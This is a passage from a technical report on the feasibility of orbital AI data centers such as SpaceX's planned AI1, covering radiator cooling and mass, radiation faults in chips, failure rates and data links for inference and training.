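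Heat from Earth adds about 125 watts per square meter, which raises the radiator's temperature from 48°C to about 57°C at the average load. At the 150-kilowatt peak, the radiator reaches about 74°C. Whether chips can work with a radiator that hot depends on the hardware that carries heat from the chips to the radiator.

### From the chip to the radiator

Heat flows only from a hotter place to a cooler one, so the temperature must drop at each step from the chip to the radiator. The heat starts at the chip's junctions, where the transistors switch, and passes through the packaging into a cold plate, a metal block with coolant running through it. The coolant carries the heat to the radiator, where it spreads through the panel and leaves as infrared. Turyshev writes this as a budget in which the junction temperature equals the radiator temperature plus the drop at each step.

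Forethought estimates that modern chips start to slow down at about 83°C to 85°C and that coolant runs 15 to 25 degrees below the chip, which limits useful coolant to 40°C to 60°C. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) arrives at the same upper limit. It estimates that the junctions in Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation planned for AI1, reach 85°C to 90°C when the coolant is at 45°C, a gap of 40 to 45 degrees. The chips must stay below 105°C, so the coolant cannot go much above 60°C.

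At average load, AI1 is just about within the limit, because the radiator is at 57°C and the coolant has to be slightly warmer. At peak load, with the radiator at 74°C, the coolant would be well over 60°C.

Musk evidently expects chips to tolerate more heat. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) quotes his claim that GPUs "are designed to operate at T=370K", which is 97°C. Even at that temperature, only 23 degrees would remain for all the temperature drops between chip and panel. Gaalema and colleagues consider a cooling system with a gap of 25 degrees, but they call it speculative and expect it to be heavier and more complex. SpaceX may have such a system. It may also plan to run at the peak only in short bursts, while the coolant is still warming up.

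Chips do less work for the same electricity when they run hotter. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that with coolant at 60°C instead of 45°C, a chip runs 14% slower and uses 29% more energy for each token (a word or piece of a word that a language model produces). The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers extrapolated them from a single operating point that Nvidia published. A hotter radiator can be smaller, but the chips could then need larger solar panels, which would offset part of the reduction in size.

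Pumping the coolant faster narrows the temperature gap between chip and radiator. If water warms by 10 degrees as it passes the chips, removing 120 kilowatts takes almost three kilograms of water a second. Halving the warming to 5 degrees doubles the flow and more than doubles the pumping power, because pressure losses grow with speed. SpaceX says its satellites will cut the power overhead of cooling by an order of magnitude. Google and Meta spend 7% to 10% of their data centers' electricity on cooling, according to Forethought, so a tenfold cut would leave around one kilowatt for AI1's pumps. One kilowatt is plausible for pumps alone, but hard to combine with the fast flow that a very hot radiator needs.

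A heat pump could get around the temperature limit by moving heat from cool chips to a hot radiator, as a refrigerator does. But the pump would need extra electricity, which would require more panels and add more heat to remove. Forethought concluded from a rough estimate that it isn't worthwhile.

### How light a radiator can be

Nishball and colleagues call cooling "the largest structural constraint for orbital compute". The Space Station's radiator system, their example, removes 70 kilowatts of heat, about half of what one modern AI rack produces. It covers 325 square meters (Tom's Hardware, also citing SemiAnalysis, gives 422) and cost $340 million to $500 million. AI1 is supposed to remove 70% more heat than the station's system with a third of the area.

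Most of that difference comes from temperature. According to Forethought, the Station's ammonia coolant leaves its radiators at about −40°C, warm enough not to freeze. A surface at 57°C radiates four times as much as one at −40°C. AI1's claimed output per square meter is about five times the Station's, so the area SpaceX gives is consistent with the physics.

Weight is the harder problem. The Station's radiators remove about 13 watts per kilogram. At that rate AI1 would need more than nine tons of radiators, but the whole satellite should weigh about two tons. Forethought estimates that new radiators could remove about 170 to 360 watts per kilogram. The estimate assumes thin carbon-fiber panels with coolant loops, weighing 3.6 kilograms per square meter in the cautious version and 2.4 in the better one. The figures include pipes and pumps, which add half the panel's own weight.

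The gain over the Station is 13-fold to 28-fold. Warmer coolant supplies a factor of about three, and lighter construction has to supply the remaining factor of five to eight. The best hardware evidence comes from carbon-composite radiators that NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center built and tested on the ground. Forethought infers about 90 watts per kilogram from those tests. That would be much better than the Station, but a 120-kilowatt radiator would still weigh 1.3 tons. Nobody has flown a radiator that is as large as a data center needs and performs as well as Forethought assumes.

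Turyshev gives a range of 2 to 10 kilograms per square meter for a complete radiator, and Forethought's estimates are near the bottom of it. At 10 kilograms, AI1's radiator would make up more than half the satellite's weight. Much of the spread comes from protection against micrometeoroids and debris, which matters more for radiators because a pinhole can drain a coolant loop but disables only one cell in a solar panel.

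The chance that a radiator gets through its mission without a puncture is

P₀ = exp(−φ × A × t)

where φ is the number of punctures per square meter per year, A is the area and t is the time in years. Suppose, purely for illustration, that φ is one in 10,000. AI1's 110 square meters would then have a 95% chance of lasting five years without a leak. A single 2,500-square-meter radiator, the size in Turyshev's one-megawatt example, would have only a 29% chance. Large radiators therefore need many separate loops with valves between them, and the valves, sensors and spare pipes add weight. This favors small satellites like AI1 over a big station.

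Musk has responded to critics that it is "safe to say SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in space", pointing to more than 10,000 Starlink satellites, Tom's Hardware reports. The fleet shows that SpaceX can build satellites that stay cool for years, but each Starlink handles much less heat than AI1 would. Van Berkel calculated that a Starlink v2 mini making 40 kilowatts would need 19 square meters of two-sided radiator at 97°C, then estimated from photographs that the actual radiator is two to three times smaller. The satellite most likely makes much less than 40 kilowatts. If it makes about 20, AI1 has to get rid of six times as much heat.

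Cooling in space takes a large and expensive radiator, as sceptics say, but not an impossibly big one. SpaceX still has to demonstrate a radiator that weighs around three kilograms per square meter and keeps working after five years of small impacts.

### Panels that cool themselves

Some designers would omit the separate radiator and spread the chips evenly behind the solar cells instead of grouping them in a rack. A solar panel generates at most about 370 watts of electricity per square meter, and one face of a panel at 35°C can radiate about 460 watts per square meter, so the back of each panel can remove all the heat its own chips make.

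Gaalema and colleagues describe a square panel, 1.7 meters on each side, that powers one kilowatt of chips. The solar cells form the front. A four-millimeter gap behind them, which is a vacuum in orbit, keeps most of their heat away from the chips. The back is a vapor chamber, a flat sealed box with a little water inside. The water boils where the chips are hot, condenses where the panel is cooler, and returns through a wick, so heat spreads across the panel without a pump. Each square meter has to radiate 367 watts from the chips, about 80 that leak through from the cells, and 12 from Earth, for a total of 459.

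About 16,600 of these panels would form a sheet 20 meters wide and 2.2 kilometers long. The sheet would weigh about 150 tons, supply 16 megawatts and fit in one Starship when rolled up. That is 112 kilowatts per ton, or about 9 kilograms per kilowatt. The chips would run at about 41°C, which saves energy and should make them last longer. The startup Sophia Space is developing flat tiles on the same principle.

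The design needs custom versions of almost every part, including very thin solar cells that combine silicon with perovskite, a cheap light-absorbing crystal. Gaalema and colleagues also allow only about 0.7 kilograms of computing hardware per kilowatt. Nvidia's computer for AI1 weighs about half a ton, or about 4 kilograms per kilowatt. Hardware that heavy would raise the design's total from 9 to more than 12 kilograms per kilowatt. Spreading the chips over kilometers also makes it harder for them to exchange data, so the design is meant only for inference.

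*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a long vertical chain of thousands of small computers. Gravity is slightly stronger at the lower end, and the orbital motion pulls the upper end outward, so the chain stays taut without a frame. Each computer has two round solar panels three meters across, a radiator of about six square meters and two kilowatts of power. A 20-megawatt chain would be tens of kilometers long. It would orbit at an altitude of about 1,600 kilometers, high enough to avoid Earth's shadow all year but exposed to more radiation.

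Each two-kilowatt unit is supposed to weigh about 10 kilograms, or 5 kilograms per kilowatt, the lowest figure in any of these designs. That is hard to believe, because the solar panels take 2 kilograms and the radiator 5, leaving 3 for the chips, the pumps, a share of the tether and a shield of water and aluminum about two centimeters thick. With hardware as heavy as Nvidia's, the computer alone would weigh 8 kilograms. The radiator, at 0.8 kilograms per square meter, is also less than half as heavy as the lightest in Turyshev's range.

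### Adding up the mass per kilowatt

If SpaceX's target of 70 kilowatts per ton refers to AI1's peak load, the satellite weighs 2.1 tons, or 14 kilograms per kilowatt of peak load and 18 per kilowatt of average load. That target is ambitious given the weight of the parts.

Forethought calculates that the solar array on Starlink V3, SpaceX's next internet satellite, weighs 554 kilograms and supplies about 50 kilowatts. At the same weight per kilowatt, AI1's array would weigh about 1,650 kilograms. Nvidia's computer would add half a ton, leaving none of the 2.1 tons for a radiator.

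SpaceX therefore needs lighter panels. Forethought also describes a stripped-down silicon array with about twice the power per kilogram, which would weigh around 790 kilograms. Adding the computer and a radiator of 260 to 400 kilograms, by Forethought's estimates, brings the total to about 1.6 tons. That leaves half a ton for the frame, engines, propellant, steering, laser links and batteries. Turyshev's lowest figures for these items on a 100-kilowatt satellite, excluding batteries, add up to about 355 kilograms before any margin. AI1 can meet its target only if nearly every part weighs close to its lowest estimate.

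The published figures for whole satellites differ by more than a factor of ten:

| Design or estimate | Kilograms per kilowatt | Tons per gigawatt | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tethered chain, Bargatin and colleagues | 5 | 5,000 | Concept |
| Self-cooling panels, Gaalema and colleagues | 9 | 9,000 | Concept |
| Musk's goal of October 2025, quoted by van Berkel | 10 | 10,000 | Company goal |
| AI1, from SpaceX | 14 to 18 | 14,000 to 18,000 | Design target |
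| Starlink v2 mini, from van Berkel | 20 | 20,000 | Flying satellite, power estimated |
| Slow scenario, Forethought | about 41 | 41,000 | Implied by its launch count |
| One-megawatt example, Turyshev | 34 to 59 | 34,000 to 59,000 | Sizing model |

The Starlink figure is too favorable. Van Berkel assumed that the panels yield 400 watts per square meter, while Forethought's numbers for the newer V3 come to about 196. At 196 watts per square meter, a v2 mini generates about 20 kilowatts and weighs about 40 kilograms per kilowatt. The lower power would also explain its small radiators. Some of a Starlink's weight is communications antennas that a data center wouldn't carry, but it also doesn't include an AI rack.

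In Forethought's slow scenario, 1,095 Starship flights launch roughly four gigawatts. At 150 tons a flight, that is about 41 kilograms per kilowatt, a figure Forethought doesn't state itself. Its cautious radiator estimate gives a similar result. The radiators weigh about 5.7 kilograms per kilowatt and make up 13% of the system's mass, so the whole system weighs about 44 kilograms per kilowatt.

Three separate estimates give roughly 40 kilograms per kilowatt for technology close to what flies today. Because customers will buy average power, not peak power, launch cost estimates should use 40 as the cautious figure and 18 as the optimistic one until SpaceX weighs a finished AI1.

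## Radiation damage and hardware that cannot be repaired

A satellite's chips have to work for about five years under much stronger radiation than on the ground, and no technician can replace the ones that fail. Most of the radiation in low Earth orbit comes from protons that Earth's magnetic field traps in the inner Van Allen belt, and from cosmic rays from outside the solar system. By Forethought's rule of thumb, the number of trapped protons falls about tenfold for every 300 kilometers closer to Earth.

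Radiation harms chips both gradually and suddenly. The gradual harm depends on the total dose, the radiation energy a chip absorbs over its life. Engineers measure this dose in rad (one rad is 0.01 joules per kilogram). Passing particles leave charge in the transistors' thin insulating layers. As the charge builds up, the transistors leak current and switch at the wrong voltage, until the chip stops working.

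A single-event effect is a sudden fault caused by one particle, which frees a burst of charge along its path. The charge can flip a stored bit, corrupt a calculation or crash the chip. The worst case is latch-up, a runaway short circuit that can destroy the component, as the European Space Agency explains in *SWARM vs. space radiation the first 10 years*.

Newer chips cope better with total dose because their thinner insulation traps less charge, according to Forethought. They have no such advantage against single events. Sensitivity to single events used to fall with each chip generation, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that the trend doesn't hold beyond the 5-nanometer generation. Packing bits more tightly also makes one particle more likely to flip several at once, according to *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a paper on a fault-tolerant AI chip for satellites.

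### Ordinary chips behind a shield

Spacecraft builders have long used radiation-hardened chips for jobs that must not fail. Some run each calculation on two or three copies of a circuit and compare the results. Van Berkel rules out hardened chips for AI computing because they are expensive, slower, and several generations behind ordinary chips. In *AI Infrastructure in Space*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that builders should decide function by function which parts need hardening. For example, a small hardened computer could steer the satellite and restart the ordinary AI chips when they crash.

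The AI chips would sit behind a shield, usually aluminum. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect a dose of about 150 rad a year behind 10 millimeters of aluminum in Google's planned orbit, at 650 kilometers, or about 750 rad in five years. A thinner shield lets in much more radiation. Turyshev gives about 5,000 rad over five years at 600 kilometers behind 3.5 millimeters.

Shielding would cost little compared with the chips it protects, but it may be too heavy. Forethought estimates that launching a 20-millimeter shell around the satellite's body would cost $200,000 at $500 per kilogram, which implies a 400-kilogram shell. The chips inside cost about $9 million. Even a shell half as thick would weigh 200 kilograms, and AI1 would have only about 150 kilograms to spare if nearly every other part met its lowest weight estimate. SpaceX could save weight by shielding only the computer, or by using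 the coolant as part of the shield, as Bargatin and colleagues propose for their tethered chain.

No practical shield stops all radiation. The protons in Google's test beam can travel about 18 millimeters through aluminum, so they would pass through a 10-millimeter shield. Thicker metal also produces secondary particles when fast particles hit it. Shielding therefore reduces total dose more than it prevents single-event effects.

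Radiation is much stronger in higher orbits. At 800 kilometers, Forethought estimates 1,000 to 2,000 rad a year behind the same 10 millimeters of shielding. Bargatin and colleagues propose flying at about 1,600 kilometers, and they expect less than 6,000 rad in five years behind a shield a few centimeters thick. That looks optimistic, since Forethought's figures imply 5,000 to 10,000 rad over five years at half the altitude, though behind a thinner shield.

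### Google's test of its Trillium chip

Breakthrough Journal's *Data Centers Won't Be In Space Anytime Soon* argues that nobody has a realistic way to protect chips from radiation in a large commercial data center. The best evidence against that view is a test of Trillium, one of Google's TPUs. Google put the chip and its server in a beam of 67-megaelectronvolt (MeV) protons at the University of California, Davis. The eight-centimeter-wide beam covered both the processor and the high-bandwidth memory stacked beside it. Delivering a five-year dose took a little over six hours at the beam's weakest setting, about 2 rad a minute, and 45 seconds at full strength.

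The chip ran at full power during the test, so its main heatsink had to stay in place, and Google aimed the beam from below to avoid it. The protons still crossed a smaller heatsink and the circuit board, which slowed many of them to below 67 MeV. Google ran memory tests, pure calculation, and a complete transformer (the type of model behind chatbots) on the chip.

The memory was the part most sensitive to total dose, and it began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, almost three times the expected five-year dose. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rad, the most that Google gave any single chip, and no chip failed permanently from total dose. The result supports Google's design, but the thickness of the shield matters. Behind Turyshev's 3.5 millimeters of shielding, a chip would reach 2,000 rad after about two years.

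Single events were more frequent. The transformer suffered one silent data corruption, meaning a wrong result without any error message, for roughly every 17 rad. Dividing the expected 150 rad a year by the dose per fault gives the rate in orbit:

| Fault | Dose per fault | Faults per chip per year | Across 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | 17 rad | about 9 | 10 an hour |
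| Memory error that the chip detects but cannot correct | 44 rad | about 3 | 4 an hour |
| Chip crash | 5,000 rad | 0.03 | one every 29 hours |

The server that controls the chips crashed more often than the chips did. Its processor caused about one crash per 450 rad, and its memory caused about one per 400 rad. In orbit, each server would crash roughly once every 17 months.

These rates are averages. Satellites get most of their trapped-proton hits over the South Atlantic, where the inner belt comes closest to Earth, and a solar storm can cause a burst of errors. Li and colleagues suggest that software save its work more often when the risk is high. According to Forethought, storm particles take about an hour to arrive, which leaves time to prepare.

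Google's paper covers one type of chip and reports only proton tests. The heavier particles in cosmic rays are rarer than protons, but each one leaves much more charge and is more likely to cause latch-up. Starcloud has tested its hardware with heavy ions at Brookhaven National Laboratory as well as with protons. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Greetings, Earthlings*, its chief executive, Philip Johnston, declined to give details of the results. Bargatin and colleagues cite older NASA tests on ordinary GPUs that found no permanent failures up to 6,000 rad, though some chips had to be restarted.

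### Why inference can tolerate errors

During inference, a silent error usually spoils one answer at most. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a chip handling one request a second would make about one such error in three million requests, which they think is probably acceptable. The model's parameters don't change during inference, so the operator can reload a clean copy at any time. Johnston says that most bit flips don't lower the quality of an answer, because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random.

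Some errors, however, affect more than one answer. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes a test of a small image-recognition system in a proton beam. After one fault, the system gave the same kind of wrong answer for 39 images in a row, at its normal speed and with no sign of trouble. An operator could catch such an error by regularly sending each satellite a few requests with known answers.

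All nine malfunctions in that test began under a wide beam that also covered the memory and other parts of the circuit board, rather than under a narrower beam that hit mainly the processor. Johnston similarly said that the H100 on Starcloud's first satellite had never needed a restart, but that power delivery and solid-state drives may need more attention. A radiation test of the AI chip alone can therefore miss the parts most likely to fail.

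### Why training is harder

Chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so a wrong number from one chip can end up in every copy of the model, and the next training step builds on it. If a group of 10,000 chips made ten silent errors an hour, a 90-day run would have almost 22,000 errors. Most would probably do little harm because averaging across thousands of chips dilutes a small error. But a flip in one of the bits that set a number's scale can turn a tiny adjustment to the model into an enormous one.

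Forethought doesn't expect silent errors to be a serious problem for training, partly because later training steps may correct earlier errors, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the effect needs further study. Silent errors also occur on the ground, and operators can reject implausibly large adjustments to the model or repeat some calculations on a second chip. Nobody has shown that these defenses work at the error rate Google measured.

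Errors that the chip detects but can't correct could cost more time. The program normally has to stop, and in an ordinary training run all the chips then go back to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. Turyshev gives a formula for the computing time lost this way:

share lost ≈ s/τ + R × (r + τ/2)

Here τ is the time between checkpoints, s is the time to save one, R is the rate of interruptions, and r is the time to restart. The τ/2 appears because an interruption destroys all the work since the last checkpoint, which on average is half an interval's worth. Suppose a run on 10,000 chips saves a checkpoint every five minutes, saving takes ten seconds, and restarting takes two minutes. At Google's rate of about four interruptions an hour, the run would lose roughly a third of its time.

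### A disagreement about memory errors

Forethought assumes 0.01 to 0.1 of these errors per GPU per year instead of about three. At 0.1, the same training run would lose about 4% of its time, nearly all of it to saving checkpoints. Forethought also reports that Google measured one uncorrectable error per 10 million inferences, and calls that rate negligible. But at one inference a second, that rate means about three errors a year, at least 30 times Forethought's estimate.

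The most likely explanation is that Forethought counts only part of the problem. Standard error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each 64-bit word so it can repair one wrong bit and detect two. Forethought estimates how often two bits flip in the same word, which two separate particles would rarely cause. An H100's 80 gigabytes of memory hold about ten billion words. If 300 random flips occurred each day and the memory repaired them daily, two would land in the same word about once in 600 years. Most uncorrectable errors must therefore come from a single particle that flips several bits or upsets the memory's control circuits. Google's beam test would detect these errors, but a calculation based on random flips would leave them out.

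Error rates on Earth also suggest that Forethought's range is too low. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an unsigned research note, gives about 0.1 uncorrectable memory errors per H100 per year in ordinary data centers. Forethought's estimate would mean that radiation in orbit adds no more errors than a chip already has on Earth.

Google's figure could be somewhat too high. Even the weakest beam delivered radiation about 7,000 times faster than a chip would receive it in orbit, so separate protons may sometimes have hit the same word before the memory could repair the first flip. But Google averaged its result over 203 errors, and only Google's figure was measured directly. Three errors a year is the better planning figure for a chip like Trillium. Nvidia's Rubin GPUs have nine times as much memory, so they could have considerably more errors.

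Data from orbit don't yet show how well data center GPUs would withstand radiation. Li and colleagues ran two Raspberry Pi computers and two small AI accelerators on the Chinese satellite BUPT-1 for about four months and saw no radiation errors, though overheating stopped their work twice. But the satellite flew at about 490 kilometers, where there are fewer protons, and its chips were much smaller than a data center GPU. Starcloud's H100 isn't a good test either, because the satellite can't run the chip continuously and a GPU can often stop the affected program after a memory error without a restart.

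Google's four-TPU satellite should give a clearer answer. If its memory stayed on for the whole year, it would have about 14 uncorrectable errors at Google's rate and less than one at Forethought's. Even if the chips ran only a tenth of the time, a single error would be strong evidence against Forethought's estimate.

### From failed chips to 38% more hardware

Radiation faults are mostly temporary, but chips also fail permanently. On the ground, technicians replace failed chips. Starcloud plans no robotic repair for at least its first few generations of satellites, and Forethought does not expect it to be feasible in the foreseeable future.

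Forethought uses a failure rate of 9% a year, taken from a Meta cluster of 16,384 H100s, which leaves 62% of the chips working after five years. Operators would buy the same number of replacement chips on the ground as in orbit. On the ground, the replacements would use the old chips' power supply and cooling, but in orbit they would need new satellites, panels, radiators and launches. Forethought's estimates of total cost therefore add 38% to the cost of launch and all hardware other than chips.

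The number of extra satellites to launch depends on what the operator needs. The fleet is missing the full 38% of its chips only at the end of the five years. On average, about 80% of the chips work during that time, so launching 25% more satellites at the start would deliver the same total computing as a fleet without failures. Turyshev's formula for this penalty is λT/(1 − e^(−λT)), where λ is the yearly failure rate and T is the satellite's life in years. It gives 1.27 for a 10% failure rate over five years. An operator that had promised customers full capacity until the last day would need to launch 60% more satellites.

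The 9% figure is doubtful. Forethought reports that Meta's cluster had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, but many of these interrupted the training run without destroying a chip. According to *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, faulty GPUs caused 148 of the interruptions, equivalent to 6.1% of the chips a year, and only about half of such faults require a new GPU. The note's central estimate is 4% a year.

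Failures in orbit could be more frequent. Forethought describes its 9% as covering latch-up and mechanical failures, but the number equals the rate it takes from Meta's cluster, so it leaves no room for them. Launch can also weaken solder joints and connectors, since a satellite endures intense vibration and up to ten times the force of gravity, as Rojas reports. The table shows how much the answer depends on the rate:

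| Yearly failures | Basis | Chips working after five years | Extra satellites for the same total computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Ground faults that need a new GPU | 82% | 11% |
| 6.1% | All faulty GPUs in Meta's cluster | 73% | 17% |
| 9% | Forethought | 62% | 25% |
| 18% | Twice Forethought's rate | 37% | 58% |

If space roughly doubled the 4% rate, the result would be close to Forethought's assumption, which is therefore a reasonable middle case, although the evidence behind it is weak.

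Failures of shared parts would add to this. In an AI1, a failed pump or power converter could disable all 72 GPUs at once. A pointing failure could do the same by turning the panels away from the Sun. Forethought attributes about a fifth of spacecraft failures to the systems that control pointing. Debris can also destroy a whole satellite.

### Spares and testing before launch

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider spare chips the simplest answer to failures. To have 72 working GPUs after five years, an AI1 would need to start with about 88 at a 4% annual failure rate, or 115 at 9%. Carrying spares is expensive because chips make up so much of the satellite's cost. For inference, it usually makes more sense to run every chip from the first day and accept a gradual decline in computing capacity. Starcloud plans to duplicate critical systems and oversize parts that wear out predictably, such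 as solar panels.

Electronics often fail early because of manufacturing defects, so a builder can remove many of the weakest chips before launch by running the computers hard for several weeks and replacing whatever breaks. This testing, called burn-in, matters more for a satellite than for a data center where a technician can replace parts later. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* cites a study in which about 1.2% of machines were chronically defective. Burn-in should catch many of those, but it can't prevent wear, latch-up, or damage during launch. It also delays putting the chips into service while newer ones are coming out.

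### Why satellites last about five years

A chip loses value even if it never fails. Forethought expects new chips to deliver five to ten times as much computing per watt every few years, so it sees little point in building a satellite to last much longer than five years. The satellite's other parts have similar lifespans. Starlink's thrusters are rated for about five years, and its cheap silicon solar cells lose about a third of their output in that time.

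Late failures are less costly when chips become obsolete, because the lost computing would have been worth less. Turyshev calculates that a 10% yearly failure rate, combined with 20% yearly progress in ground chips, raises the cost of useful computing by a factor of 1.93. Progress alone raises it by a factor of 1.58, so the failures add 22%, compared with 27% if chips kept their full value.

Ground operators also own aging chips, but they have more options. A reader who commented on Forethought's study pointed out that they can keep old chips running, sell them, or replace them early and keep the building and power supply. A satellite has to come down when its design life ends, even if its chips are still useful. But Johnston argues that because power in orbit costs almost nothing after launch, an old chip could stay worth running longer there than on Earth. Starcloud is designing for five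 to six years and may be able to go beyond that, but only if the thrusters, panels and coolant loops also last.

A five-year life also means part of every year's production only replaces old satellites. SpaceX would have to launch about 1,700 AI1s a year just to keep one gigawatt in orbit.

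## Data links: which AI work can run in orbit

An orbital data center has to exchange data with the ground, and perhaps with other satellites. Each link has a delay, which is the time a signal takes to arrive, and a capacity, which is the amount of data that gets through each second. Distance sets the minimum delay, while capacity depends mostly on the equipment. A chatbot tolerates delay and needs little capacity, but training a large model across many satellites needs enormous capacity.

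### How long users would wait

Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a signal takes about four milliseconds to reach a satellite 600 kilometers overhead and return. But satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit are rarely overhead when people are busiest, because they fly over places where the Sun is rising or setting. At noon, a user near the equator is about 10,000 kilometers from the nearest point under the orbit.

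*Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026) calculated round-trip times to satellites at 650 kilometers. A user directly under the orbit would wait about 5 milliseconds. A user 10,000 kilometers away would wait about 80 milliseconds if other satellites relayed the signal, or 150 if it went by fiber to a ground station under the orbit. Fiber takes longer because cables rarely run straight and because light travels about 50% faster in a vacuum than in glass (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites*).

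These figures assume that a satellite on the nearest part of the orbit can answer. But each satellite circles Earth in about 97 minutes, so the one that holds a user's conversation could be on the far side of the planet 50 minutes later. Light takes about 74 milliseconds to travel halfway around the 44,100-kilometer orbit, or almost 150 for the round trip. The operator could avoid this delay by moving the conversation to a closer satellite.

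Few uses of AI would suffer from the added delay. Someone who already waits a second for a chatbot's first word won't notice another tenth of a second, and the rest of the answer would arrive at its normal pace. The delay may matter more for an AI agent that writes software, because the agent has to wait for a round trip each time it runs a test on a computer on the ground. But 200 such steps at 80 milliseconds each would add only 16 seconds to a task that might take an hour. A robot that has to react within a few milliseconds, however, would need its model nearby.

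### Capacity between orbit and the ground

Text needs very little data-link capacity. *Space AI Infrastructure* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 billion calculations to generate one token. If SpaceX's AI1 satellite sustained a tenth of its advertised peak speed, it would produce about 2.6 million tokens a second. At four bytes per token, that is about 80 megabits a second, less than many home internet connections can carry. A gigawatt of AI1 satellites would send down about 0.7 terabits a second. Images, video and long documents would need much more, and a coding agent might send the same files back and forth many times.

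Ordinary radio links to satellites are too slow for some AI work. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an Earth-observation satellite sends data at 220 megabits a second, and only while passing over a ground station. Uploading a new trillion-parameter model at that speed, with one byte per parameter, would take about 10 hours of contact.

Lasers are much faster. In 2023 NASA's TBIRD mission sent data from low Earth orbit to the ground at 200 gigabits a second, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues still listed as the leading result in late 2025. At that speed, the same model would take 40 seconds to send. Clouds block lasers, though, and turbulent air distorts them. An operator would need ground stations in several dry places and a way to relay data between satellites to one above a station with clear skies. If four stations were each cloudy 30% of the time, and their weather were unrelated,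 all four would be cloudy at once less than 1% of the time.

SpaceX plans to avoid the weather problem by sending AI1's results by laser to Starlink, which reaches users by radio. Radio passes through clouds much better than laser light does. SpaceX hasn't published the speed of AI1's links. Starcloud has ordered more than 50 Starlink laser terminals for at least 25 of its own satellites, according to Converge Digest's *Starcloud taps SpaceX Starlink laser links for orbital data centers*. Each terminal carries up to 25 gigabits a second over as much as 4,000 kilometers, which is over a hundred times the rate needed for the text a 200-kilowatt satellite would produce. Using these terminals would make Starcloud depend on SpaceX for communications as well as launches.

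Starlink's radio links to the ground might fill up before the lasers do, but text alone probably wouldn't fill them. Wang and colleagues simulated 320 computing satellites, each as powerful as one Nvidia rack, and 640 relay satellites that could each send 10 gigabits a second to the ground. With five million people using the system at once, most got answers fast enough for a chat. The relays had an average of 1.3 megabits a second for each user, hundreds of times what a stream of text needs. The simulation overestimates computing performance because it includes only how fast the chips calculate, while the speed of their memory usually limits how fast they generate text.

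### Faster links between satellites

Commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits a second. Starlink's are at the top of that range and work at distances of up to about 5,400 kilometers. On the ground, each of Google's AI chips can exchange hundreds of gigabits a second with other chips, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that Project Suncatcher needs about 10 terabits a second per link, 100 times Starlink's speed.

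Long-distance links are slow because little of the light arrives. A beam from a 10-centimeter telescope spreads to at least 190 meters wide after 5,000 kilometers. If the laser sends five watts, a receiving telescope of the same size collects at most 1.6 millionths of a watt. The fiber-optic equipment in data centers is much faster, but it must receive about 10 millionths of a watt for each wavelength of light. Each wavelength can carry a separate stream of 400 gigabits a second.

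Flying the satellites closer together solves this problem, since halving the distance quadruples the light received. Google's team calculates that at about 300 kilometers or less, one telescope would collect enough light for 24 wavelengths at once, which together would carry 9.6 terabits a second.

At much shorter distances, a link can also use several beams side by side. A beam with a radius *a* stays narrow over a distance of roughly

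L = π × a² / λ

where λ is the wavelength, 1.55 micrometers. A beam 10 centimeters wide stays narrow for about 5 kilometers, and one 2.5 centimeters wide for about 320 meters. Satellites within 320 meters of each other could therefore replace one 10-centimeter telescope with a four-by-four array of smaller ones, each with its own beam. In principle, 16 beams with 24 wavelengths each would carry about 150 terabits a second.

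Neighboring satellites in Google's 81-satellite formation are only 100 to 200 meters apart, which is closer than the target of 10 terabits a second requires, since a link with 24 wavelengths would nearly reach that rate at 300 kilometers. The short distance leaves room for faster links later and keeps the delay between neighbors under a microsecond. But the satellites also circle one another, so each laser must continually track its neighbor.

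In a bench test, Google sent 800 gigabits a second each way through open air over a short distance, with both ends stationary. That is eight times the speed of a Starlink link but only a twelfth of what the design needs. Troch and colleagues suggest radio as an alternative at these distances, because a wider beam is easier to aim. A ground test reached 221 gigabits a second over 500 meters.

Li and colleagues argue that links in orbit are interrupted too often for the constant, lossless communication that AI training and large-scale inference rely on. This is true of links to the ground and links between satellites in different orbits, but satellites in a formation, or close together along the same orbit, can stay in view of each other all the time.

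### Why inference fits on one satellite

Whether a satellite can run a model alone depends mainly on memory. AI1's 72 GPUs are due to have 288 gigabytes each, about 20 terabytes in total. Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, would take up about a quarter of a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Even a ten-trillion-parameter model would fill about half the memory.

The rest of the memory would hold the conversations. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new word. Troch and colleagues report a 12.6-gigabyte cache for a 32,000-token prompt to Qwen3. At that size, an AI1 could hold about 1,600 conversations at once.

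On the ground, operators often get more out of their chips by using one set of machines to process prompts and another to generate answers. Each request's cache then has to move once between them. Moving a 12.6-gigabyte cache takes one second at 100 gigabits a second, 0.13 seconds at 800, and four seconds over Starcloud's 25-gigabit links. Each additional 1,000 kilometers adds only 3.3 milliseconds. An operator could also transfer the cache to move a conversation to a closer satellite.

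Another method splits each layer of the model between two machines. One handles attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, and the other handles the rest, so data has to go back and forth at every layer for every token. Qwen3 has 94 layers. If the machines were on satellites 100 kilometers apart, the signals would travel 18,800 kilometers for each token, which takes 63 milliseconds and limits the model to about 16 tokens a second. Troch and colleagues conclude that this method works only if the satellites are within about a kilometer of each other.

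SpaceX needs neither method if it accepts somewhat less efficient use of its chips. Van Berkel, who is pessimistic about training in orbit, also considers inference promising as long as each satellite works alone.

### Van Berkel's case against training

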